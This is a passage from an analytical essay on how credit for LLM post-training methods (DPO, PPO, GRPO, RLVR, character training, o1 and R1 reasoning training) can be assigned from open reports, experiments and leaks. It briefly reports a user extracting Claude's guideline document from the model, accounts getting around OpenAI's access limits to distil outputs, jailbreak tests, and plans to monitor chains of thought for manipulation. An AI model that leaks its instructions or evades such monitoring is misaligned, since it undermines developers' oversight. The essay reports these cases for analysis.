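| DPO | Stanford, 2023 | University |
| On-policy distillation of language models | Google DeepMind; Tsinghua and Microsoft, 2023 | Closed lab; university and company |
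| GRPO | DeepSeek, 2024 | Open lab |
| RLVR, under that name | Ai2, 2024 | Nonprofit |
| MOPD | Xiaomi, 2026 | Open lab |

DPO is the only technique here that a university team invented largely alone and that became standard in large open models. Universities also helped start RLHF and on-policy distillation, but companies developed the versions now in use. An organization's category can also change. OpenAI was still a nonprofit that published its methods when it introduced PPO.

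Open developers owe a good deal to closed labs and don't always acknowledge it. Lambert traces the practice of training in several rounds, which Meta and Nvidia both followed, to Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI. For qualities such as helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi had a language model score answers against written rubrics. DeepSeek went further with V4 and replaced the conventional reward model with the model in training, which judges answers against rubrics and gets better at judging through the same reinforcement learning. Both methods resemble Constitutional AI and the rule-based reward models that OpenAI described for GPT-4, but neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek cites Anthropic or OpenAI when describing them. The idea may have become so common that nobody thinks to cite it, in which case a closed lab has lost credit through what Merton called obliteration by incorporation.

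These recipes also help answer whether feedback from models has replaced feedback from people, which Chalkidis's audit left open. It largely has at DeepSeek, which reports that V4 needed only a small and varied set of human annotations. Lambert could only guess that the closed labs still use some human preference data and that machine-written data has a much bigger role.

### From open models to closed ones

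Closed labs probably work in roughly the same way. Their staff read the same papers, and people move between closed and open labs, as Timbers did when he went from DeepMind to Ai2. Developers have also converged on similar methods without coordinating. DeepSeek and Ai2 arrived at similar recipes within weeks of each other in late 2024, and Lambert had found earlier that year that Meta and Nvidia trained their models in much the same way.

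Apple's 2024 models provide something close to a test of whether one lab's recipe can be inferred from another's. Apple built them for its own products, but described their post-training in a report soon after the others. The outline was what an outsider would have predicted from Llama 3: several rounds of preference training, a reward model to filter answers, and a great deal of work on data. But Apple used online reinforcement learning with a method of its own, where Meta had used DPO. Someone who inferred Apple's recipe from Meta's would have got the stages roughly right but credited the wrong inventors for the algorithm.

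DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4 was only three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning, which suggests that open recipes contain most of what a developer needs to get close. It is weaker evidence that closed labs use the same recipes, because different recipes can lead to similar results. The same researchers rated V4 about level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public tests of agentic tasks, yet the reports on the previous versions of those two models describe no merging of specialists by distillation. Their developers, Moonshot and Zhipu, also disagree about how random a model's answers should be during reinforcement learning. According to Timbers, one recommends starting with high randomness and lowering it, and the other recommends the reverse.

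The sample is also small, with three of the five recipes from 2026 using MOPD. Even if these were a random sample of all frontier recipes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The uncertainty is greater than that because the sample is not random, as these developers read and copy one another's reports.

Lambert and Timbers warn against reading too much into the simplest recipes. Lambert said that OLMo 3 had stretched Ai2's ability to organize the work, and that its plain three-stage recipe partly reflected this. He added that such a recipe can produce a strong model but "is not representative of what all the frontier labs are doing". A large company can give each specialist model to a separate team, which a small nonprofit cannot. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert estimated that Tülu 3 had cost more than $1 million, while Llama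 3.1 had cost more than $50 million and involved a post-training team of about 200.

Ai2 publishes enough for others to rerun its training and measure what each part contributes, but its recipes are the least like those of the frontier labs, which limits their use in assigning credit. DeepSeek and Xiaomi are probably closer to the frontier, but they leave out more. DeepSeek's formula gives each teacher a weight, and Xiaomi's includes a number that balances the teachers against the verifiable reward. Neither developer gives these values where it describes the method, whereas OpenAI gave β for InstructGPT and Meta gave it for Llama 3. Lambert has urged Nvidia to release some of its teacher models, without which outsiders cannot properly study how the merging works. He also cautioned that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 may be more like the other 2026 models than their reports suggest, because each developer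 chooses how to present its work.

Lambert and Timbers's view that closed labs use complex recipes is a well-informed judgment, but it is not independent evidence that those labs use MOPD. Much of what they know about current frontier practice comes from the same open reports, and Lambert said he had tried and failed to get labs to share how they divide their computing power.

Copying is a more serious problem for the comparison. Lambert calls training on the outputs of stronger models a fundamental part of successful post-training, and Timbers suspects that Chinese labs learn from the leading closed models as well as from their own specialists. If so, some of an open model's good behaviour may come from alignment training at OpenAI or Anthropic that nobody has described, and a reader of the open recipe would give too much credit to the techniques it lists. This could mislead readers about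 DPO, for example. If Lambert is right that DPO mainly repairs the effects of imitating other models, it would be valuable to Ai2 but of little use to a frontier lab, which has no better model to imitate.

The comparison is weakest for safety. Most of the detail in the 2026 reports is about mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, where progress is easy to measure. Xiaomi says that it trained a safety specialist and that a language model graded answers against rubrics, but it gives more detail about its coding tasks, including the number of each kind. An outsider can therefore use the open recipes to make a fair guess at how a closed lab teaches a model to program, but they help much less in guessing how it teaches a model to refuse a dangerous request.

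## What outside experiments can and cannot establish

Researchers who cannot see a lab's recipe can still test a published technique against a rival by training a copy of an open model with each and comparing the results. This shows which technique is better for that model and data. It is harder to know whether the answer holds for a frontier model. The 2024 comparisons of DPO with PPO can be checked against a frontier lab's experience, because Meta reported its own with both algorithms a few months later.

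### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tried to explain why models trained with DPO did best on many academic benchmarks at the time, even though many people believed that PPO had produced the leading chatbots. They assumed this belief was true, and it may well have been, but their reference for Claude is just the chatbot's web address, which doesn't document how it was trained.

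"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" first proves that any model PPO can produce from a set of comparisons also minimises DPO's loss, but that some models that minimise DPO's loss could not come from PPO. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C, and the only comparison in the data prefers A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the model stops giving B, however it divides its answers between A and C. DPO could therefore produce a model that gives A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent, although nobody rated C. PPO could not, because its penalty for drifting from the original model rules out any answer that model never gave.

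The same weakness appeared in real training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a public dataset of safety comparisons, and a separate model rated 99.5 percent of the PPO version's answers safe and 55.4 percent of the DPO version's. Much of the reason for DPO's low score was a mismatch between the data and the model. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset, DPO reached 71.8 percent. When they also had the model write new answers for a reward model to label, over several rounds, DPO reached 99.9 percent, though its answers were less helpful than PPO's. On difficult programming problems, PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2 to 22.4 percent. DPO reduced it to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless snippets of code.

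PPO did well only after careful tuning. With small batches of data and default settings, it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory programming problems from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. Three adjustments raised the score to 44.4 percent. One was to let the reference model slowly follow the model being trained, a detail that Xu and colleagues trace to the InstructGPT paper and that few others had discussed. On the same problems, tuned PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning with 7 billion parameters (29.4 against 30.0 percent) and clearly better only with larger models, so a team that tested only the smallest model would have concluded that PPO doesn't help with programming.

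In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Ai2 and the University of Washington found a much smaller difference between the algorithms. They trained the open model Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets. The best dataset raised the model's average score on tests of six kinds of ability from 56.8 to 61.0, and the worst lowered it to 51.5. They also trained the model with PPO on five of the datasets. PPO did better than DPO every time, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, or 0.7 on average. With DPO, scores on the best and worst of those five datasets differed by 6.3 points.

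The data mattered more because it determines which answers either algorithm trains the model to give. Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, seem to have often preferred toxic answers, and training on one set of their choices cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. In UltraFeedback, the best dataset, each answer has separate grades for several qualities as well as an overall grade. Averaging the separate grades instead of using the overall grade added 0.7 points, as much as switching to PPO did on average, but few people would think to credit anyone with inventing such a change.

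Averages can also mislead readers about alignment. PPO's safety scores were 2.3 points higher than DPO's on average, but this advantage came entirely from a Chatbot Arena dataset, where PPO lowered safety scores less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO models scored very slightly lower on safety.

Both teams preferred PPO, and Ivison and colleagues also found it 0.8 points better than DPO when they started from Llama 3 8B. Meta, however, tried both for its own post-training of Llama 3 and preferred DPO. These findings can all be correct, because Meta had different data, larger models and a modified version of DPO. But an outsider who assumed in the spring of 2024 that Meta would use the better algorithm, and concluded from the experiments that this was PPO, would have credited the wrong inventors.

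Results do not always carry over even between small models. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training, the older 13-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.4 points, while the newer 8-billion-parameter model's fell by 6.9.

Researchers have since turned to GRPO, with equally mixed results. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) found that GRPO beat both DPO and supervised fine-tuning on questions about cause and effect, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. But *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found little difference between PPO and GRPO in a short run training a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, with rewards of 0.567 and 0.575.

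### Larger experiments on reinforcement learning

A better approach is to measure how a technique's benefit changes as training gets longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) did this for RLVR, mostly on mathematics. The work took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), about 20 times as many as Tice and colleagues needed for each model they trained from scratch.

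Six of the nine authors listed a university affiliation, but most of the work was done at Meta. Khatri and colleagues complained that progress in reinforcement learning depends on large experiments, which "sidelines most of the academic community". *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a later study of reinforcement learning for language models, did use a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University for part of its work. But most outside inventors would need a company's help to run anything as large as the Meta study.

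The researchers measured how often a model solved mathematics problems that they had held out of its training. They found that this success rate, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power *C* increases:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- *R*₀ is the success rate at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling, which the model approaches if training continues for long enough.
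- *C*_mid is the amount of computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

A technique can therefore help in two ways, by raising the ceiling or by getting the model there sooner. Experiments that stop early can fail to distinguish the two. In an invented example, two methods start at 20 percent, and *B* is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 percent but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first method leads by 35 percent to 30. After 16,000, the second leads by 54 percent to 48.

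Khatri and colleagues saw real reversals of this kind. Their main findings were:

| Design choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Replacing the loss from DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, with one called CISPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Using larger batches of prompts | Slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
| Allowing longer answers | Slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
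| Updating the model while it is still writing answers | Much faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Changing how rewards are rescaled | Little difference |
| Writing more answers to each of fewer prompts | Little difference |

The paper's summary also lists the choice of training problems among the factors that mainly affect speed, but in one of the paper's tests, dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the performance ceiling.

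The first entry, more precise arithmetic, is the most striking. Nobody would include it in a history of alignment, yet it raised the ceiling by nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about two. The Chinese company MiniMax had found the problem and the fix, and Khatri and colleagues credit it. They also say that their final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods and introduces no new ones, and they cite a source for nearly every component. Readers can see who contributed what and how much it helped, which is rare. But the study does not show that Meta has trained any of its products with ScaleRL.

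The researchers then removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, and the main effect of a removal was slower training. Even the precise arithmetic made little difference to the model with 8 billion parameters once the other components were in place, but it helped again in a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Such overlap makes credit hard to divide, because a component can add nine points to a plain recipe, almost nothing to a better one, and something again in a bigger model.

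For the longest run, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the model levelled off near 0.65. A simpler curve, of the kind used for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve also worked for Scout when fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

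These forecasts are impressive, but each predicts the later part of a run from the earlier part, with the same model and data. Nobody predicted Scout's ceiling from the smaller model's, and Scout's turned out to be much higher. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the wider research on how post-training scales has also taken the starting model as given. Outsiders cannot download the pretrained models behind Claude or GPT, so they cannot fit the first part of those curves.

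Small experiments can also miss failures. The standard method that Khatri and colleagues started with became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a team with less compute would have thought it worked. Their longest run used as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a companion to R1, and ran on newer chips. But closed labs had probably used far more by then, since Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

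### Rebuilding character training

Outsiders sometimes try to rebuild a method that a lab has described but not released. The clearest example is character training, which is post-training that shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values, such as how curious or frank it is, more than what it knows.

Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 and outlined it in *Claude's Character* (2024). Amanda Askell, who leads this work, described the steps in a podcast interview that Lambert quotes in RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*. People write the traits they want Claude to have. Claude then writes messages that would bring out each trait, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Next, Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings and uses it to teach Claude the traits, according to a passage from Anthropic's post that the software blogger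 Willison (2024) quoted. The post adds that researchers closely check how each trait changes Claude's behaviour.

This description of the method does not give the full list of traits, the amount of data or where character training falls among the other stages. Before the open reconstruction, Lambert called the subject "effectively unstudied in the public domain".

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built what they describe as the first open version. Sharan Maiya was at the University of Cambridge and Henning Bartsch at ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. Their co-authors included Lambert at Ai2 and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. They trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to take on each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one. The method works as follows:

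1. The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease", which they call a constitution.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without seeing it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these.

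To test whether the character had changed, the researchers asked each model to choose one of two traits and answer in that character without naming it. GLM 4.5 Air then guessed the trait from the answer. After 25,000 such choices, the researchers could rank about 150 traits by how often the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from a moderate 0.44 before training to 0.87 after the researchers trained them all on the loving character.

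The new characters were also hard to dislodge. In one test, the original model answered the first question in its usual helpful tone, and the trained model answered the second. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from the second answer. It scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama, compared with 0.79 for a version without the self-written data. The other two models also improved with that data. This is good evidence that the third step, which does not appear in Anthropic's outline, is useful.

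The evidence for quality is weaker. GLM 4.5 Air judged the trained Llama's answers more coherent than those of an ordinary Llama with the constitution in its prompt 89 percent of the time, but for Gemma the figure was 56.5 percent, with a standard error of 6. The student models had learned to copy GLM 4.5 Air's own answers, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using it as the judge risks circularity. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to about 47 with the loving character and about 48 with one devoted to human flourishing. This loss matters for alignment, although Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the malicious character caused notable losses on standard benchmarks.

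### From a working technique to a lab's recipe

If all of these results hold up, they show that a company could give an assistant a stable character in this way, but not whether Anthropic does. The open version differs from Anthropic's outline at almost every step. Claude ranked its own answers, while the small models learned from a different company's model. Anthropic also trained a preference model, which DPO does not use. Hubinger's name on the paper does not settle whether Anthropic uses this method, because according to the paper, the labs have not disclosed the full details. Citing the paper as an account of how Anthropic trains Claude could therefore wrongly credit Claude's personality to the Stanford researchers who invented DPO.

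The post *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* suggests that character training helps explain why Claude 3 Opus often spells out its motives and seems unusually well aligned. That is plausible, but Anthropic says it introduced character training with the Claude 3 models, and the post quotes a description of Claude 3 Sonnet as less deeply aligned. If both models had the same character training, it cannot be the whole explanation. Some of what people admire in Claude's character may also come from pretraining, since Anthropic wrote in a post about its *persona selection model* that human-like behaviour seems to be the default in AI assistants.

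An experiment on an open model can show that a technique works in the setting tested, but not that a lab uses the technique, learned it from the person who published it, or gained much from it. Larger experiments could not show these things either, because all three depend on what happens inside the company.

A successful experiment makes it somewhat more likely that a lab uses the method, since labs presumably look for methods that work, but several methods often work. If five published methods each stop a small model from flattering its users, and a lab uses only one of them, the average probability of use across the five is 20 percent, however convincing the experiments are. A failed experiment doesn't rule out use, although a lab is unlikely to keep a method that ruins its model. DPO scored zero on Xu and colleagues' hardest programming problems, and Meta still used it for Llama 3.

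Outside experiments can't establish where a lab got an idea, as the overlap between Tice and colleagues' work and Anthropic's showed. How much a lab gains from a technique also depends on what the lab already had, as ScaleRL's use of more precise arithmetic showed. Outsiders usually add a technique to a fairly plain recipe, so they will tend to overestimate what it would add to a frontier lab's. They can also underestimate it, as with PPO's results on the smallest programming model.

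### Credit for merit alone

One reply is that much of this doesn't matter. If careful experiments show that a technique works, its inventor deserves credit, whatever any lab does with it. Rafailov and colleagues would deserve credit for DPO even if no closed lab had ever tried it. Anyone can check the evidence for credit based on such experiments, a lab cannot withhold that credit by keeping quiet, and it rewards people for publishing things that others can use. Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and models, so other researchers can study character training whether or not Anthropic does it the same way.

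The reply is convincing for some purposes. A university deciding whom to promote, or a funder looking for researchers with good ideas, can mostly rely on merit. The reply is less useful to a funder who wants to know whether outside research makes frontier models safer, since a technique can be excellent without affecting those models. It also doesn't establish who was first if a lab had the same idea earlier and kept it private.

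A technique's merit also depends on the setting. The 2024 evidence indicated that PPO was the better algorithm for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on public data, and Meta's experience shows why nobody should have extended that finding to other settings. Giving credit for merit also favours techniques that are easy to test. Outsiders can check a method for solving mathematics problems on a small model in a few days. If a method prevents a kind of deception that appears only in the most capable models, its inventor can earn credit for merit only if a lab runs the experiment and publishes the result.

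## What staff statements and leaks add

People who work at a lab know which techniques it uses, and some discuss them on social media, in interviews or after leaving for other jobs. Internal documents also occasionally leak. These sources can answer questions that no outside experiment can, but the answers are usually only a sentence or two long and come from someone with a stake in them.

The invention of reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, is the best case to examine. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and described its method, and an OpenAI executive then said publicly that the two companies had found some of the same ideas. His statement can be compared with dated publications, because researchers had been publishing parts of the method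 since 2022.

### From STaR to R1

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how a model could learn to reason from its own attempts. All four researchers were at Stanford University, and one was also at Google. Their model answered a large set of questions and wrote out its reasoning each time. The researchers kept only the reasoning that had led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it work backwards to the reasoning. Trained this way, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5 percent on a test of common sense, almost as high as a model 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly.

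The STaR paper notes that its training loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is essentially the reward used in RLVR. It also cites Expert Iteration, an older reinforcement learning technique, as an inspiration.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI published in May 2023, compared reward models that judge only a solution's final answer with ones that judge every step. The researchers hired people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, trained a reward model on the labels, and had it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. Its picks were right 78.2 percent of the time, well above the rate for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers thought judging steps was also better for alignment, since a model rewarded only for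 its answers may reach them by bad reasoning.

OpenAI's staff chose not to use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, though they called doing so a natural next step. They knew about STaR, because the paper cites it as evidence that models can reach right answers through wrong reasoning. They also fine-tuned the solution-writing model on its own correct solutions, which is close to one round of STaR. They didn't cite STaR there, and said the step was only meant to teach the model a format.

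Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO in February 2024. It scores each answer against a group of answers to the same question, which does away with PPO's extra network, often about as large as the model itself. If *r_i* is the reward for answer *i*, and **r** is the list of rewards for the whole group, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

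where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three are right, each right answer gets only +0.58, so right answers count for more when they are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

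Training with GRPO, using 64 answers to each question, raised the DeepSeek model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. In this experiment, a trained reward model scored the answers, rather than a program that checks them. DeepSeek had therefore published the algorithm it would use for R1, but not yet how it would use it.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. OpenAI stated that it had trained the model's chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model improved with more training and more time to think. It did not name the algorithm or explain where the rewards came from. It hid the raw chains of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

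Ai2 introduced the term RLVR in *Tulu 3* in November 2024. Lambert, who helped introduce it, later said in *Lecture 5* of his post-training course that the key ideas behind RLVR were not new and that researchers had explored them before o1 and R1 made them mainstream.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with simple rules to check the answers and no examples of reasoning to imitate. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning first, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a broader mixture of data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. On the same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described Kimi 1.5,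 a reasoning model it had trained in a similar way.

### Guesses about o1

Between September and January, outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) suggested that o1 might generate several lines of reasoning in parallel and use reinforcement learning to pick the most promising, much like Quiet-STaR, a successor to STaR. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) offered a roadmap for reproducing o1, on the premise that it reasons by searching through alternatives, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did.

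Both groups worded these ideas as guesses or assumptions, but readers could still have concluded that o1 depended on Quiet-STaR or on search, which is how presumed use begins. R1 weakened the case for both beliefs, because DeepSeek rivalled o1 on mathematics and coding with a much simpler method. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried tree search and step-by-step reward models but couldn't get either to work well enough to keep. OpenAI had different models and far more step-by-step labels, so it might have made them work.

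### Mark Chen's statement

On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1.

Customers were using o1 four months before R1 came out, so OpenAI clearly had a working method by then, and its claim to have been first does not depend on Chen's word. Chen confirmed that this method overlapped with the one DeepSeek had published. Before that, outsiders could only infer a resemblance from how the two models behaved.

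He had a motive to say so, because R1's apparent low cost had just sent the US stock market down and it helped OpenAI to point out that it had got there first. But "independently" was generous to DeepSeek, since OpenAI was about to accuse it of using outputs from OpenAI's models. The word weakened OpenAI's own case, which usually makes a statement more believable.

But Chen could not have known everything DeepSeek's staff had read or heard, so the word is partly his inference from their paper. Like every competitor, they could certainly read OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept working with more computing power, which must have saved some of them months of doubt. Lambert calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication", which fits the dates about as well as Chen's description does. DeepSeek did have GRPO seven months before o1 appeared,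 so at least that part of the method was its own.

The table sets out what each group can claim.

| Group | What the dated public record supports | What Chen's statement adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First to release a model that showed this kind of training works at scale | Its method shared some core ideas with R1's |
| DeepSeek | Invented GRPO, and published a method that produced a rival to o1 | An OpenAI executive's view that it found some of the ideas independently |
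| Ai2 | Named RLVR and published an open recipe that used it, two months before R1 | Nothing |
| STaR's inventors | Published a way to train a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022 | Nothing |

Chen did not specify which ideas the two companies had in common, when OpenAI found them, or who at OpenAI thought of them. He also did not mention anyone outside the two companies. His statement is therefore not evidence that o1 was trained with GRPO or that OpenAI built on STaR. He said "some", so DeepSeek may not have found other important ingredients.

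The STaR researchers' case is the hardest to judge. OpenAI staff had read their paper by May 2023 at the latest, but rewarding a model for right answers is a fairly obvious idea, and Expert Iteration was older. STaR also discards failed attempts, apart from the retries with hints, while GRPO uses them to make similar attempts less likely. Credit depends on which technique is meant. Outsiders were the first to publish the idea of training a model on its own successful reasoning, and OpenAI may have used it without saying so, but OpenAI probably invented large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of thought first and did not publish it.

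The idea may also have been impractical until models improved. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the R1 paper for *Nature*, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that if a model makes 15 guesses at a problem and all are wrong, it gets no reward and learns nothing, so it must already be good enough to succeed occasionally. According to Lambert, several sources suggest that this kind of training became practical only with models from about 2024 onwards. A university team with a 6-billion-parameter model in 2022 could have had the right idea but no way to show its value. This would explain why several companies succeeded within months of one another, as Merton would have expected.

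### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

The day after Chen's post, Shibu (2025), in *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, reported OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had used its work. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, that is, of training R1 on answers from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper along with the referees' correspondence. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web data, including any AI-generated text already there. Science News reported that they wrote in the paper that this data could have included outputs from OpenAI's models,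 but not intentionally.

The denial covers only reasoning examples, so it doesn't rule out that other text from OpenAI helped. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check it, because DeepSeek did not release its training data either. R1-Zero is better evidence than the denial, because DeepSeek reports giving it no reasoning examples after pretraining. OpenAI's secrecy also supports DeepSeek's account, since o1's users never saw its raw chains of thought and copying them would have been difficult. DeepSeek could still have copied the answers or the summaries.

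Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who was another of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested to him that the recipe was good enough without them. Lambert's lecture includes one such attempt, Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers released their code, data and model in February 2025. They used ordinary PPO with simple rules for checking answers. GRPO saves computing power but does not seem to be essential, so people who credit it with making reasoning models possible are probably overstating its role.

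OpenAI returned to the subject in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. Geo News' *Is DeepSeek distilling US models to train its own models?* relays Reuters' account of the memo. OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. These accusations are specific, and OpenAI would be able to see suspicious activity on its own systems, but it is also a competitor asking lawmakers to take its side. Even if the accusations are all true, they do not show that R1 learned from the collected outputs, or how much.

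Chen's compliment and OpenAI's complaint can both be correct, because a company can discover a method independently and still train on someone else's data. Distillation would hardly affect DeepSeek's claim to have thought of the method, but it would weaken the claim to have validated it, since a model that had imitated o1 would be poor evidence that the published recipe works alone. Replications such as Open-Reasoner-Zero are better evidence of whether it does than anything either company has said.

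### Why reasoning matters for alignment

Developers use the same methods to train models for alignment and for competition mathematics. Lambert points out that RLHF and RLVR use the same algorithms and differ only in where the reward comes from. A lab that learns how to keep a long reinforcement learning run stable on mathematics problems can use that knowledge when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests.

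DeepSeek did roughly this in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, which aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful while continuing to improve its reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, this stage added rewards from neural networks trained on human preferences, which DeepSeek had left out of the earlier round. GRPO is thus an alignment technique as well as a mathematical one, though few people would list it that way.

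OpenAI claimed a more direct benefit. It taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and reported large gains over GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult harmful prompts | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Compliance with harmless borderline requests | 91.0% | 93.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The last row shows that o1-preview did not pass the other tests by refusing everything. If reasoning produced much of this improvement, whoever worked out how to train models to reason deserves some of the credit for o1's safety. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much credit they deserve.

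OpenAI also said it had decided not to train o1's chain of thought to comply with company policies or to please users. It hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and reasoned that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. Such a decision may matter as much for safety as a new technique, but a count of techniques would not include it.

Chen's statement leaves open whether OpenAI rewarded o1 only for its answers, a question that bears directly on alignment. Kambhampati objects that rewarding only answers reinforces everything a model wrote on the way to a correct one, including mistakes and dead ends. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had made a similar argument for judging every step, but nobody outside the company knows whether it followed their advice.

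### The guidelines recovered from Claude

In late November 2025, days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss published a long text he had recovered from the model. It read like guidelines from Anthropic and described the character the company wanted Claude to have, how Claude should weigh safety and ethics against being helpful, and how it should treat the businesses and people who use it.

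The recovered text was weak evidence by itself, because language models can invent convincing documents. In early December 2025, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed on X that it was based on a real document and wrote that Anthropic "did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She added that the recovered versions were not always accurate but were mostly faithful, and that Anthropic was still revising the document and planned to publish it. Anthropic published the finished version as Claude's constitution in January 2026.

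The leak gave outsiders a fairly good copy of the document about two months early. It also led Anthropic to confirm a fact about Claude's training more than five months before Kutasov and colleagues explained how the company trains models on constitutional documents. Askell's short reply is better evidence that a lab used a method than most of what labs publish, because she named the model's developer, the document and one of the training stages.

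The leak reveals much less about credit for the method. Askell wrote that she had been working on the document for some time, which is evidence about who wrote it. It does not show who first thought of training Claude on such a document, or whether that person had read Korbak, Dearnaley or Turner. The phrase "including in SL" also leaves open whether Anthropic trained Claude on the text itself, on conversations that follow it, or on other documents about it, and the inventors would be different in each case.

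The document may also get too much credit for Claude's behaviour because people can read it. It has a memorable nickname, the "soul document", and is more interesting than a description of how Anthropic filters its data.

### Interviews and talks

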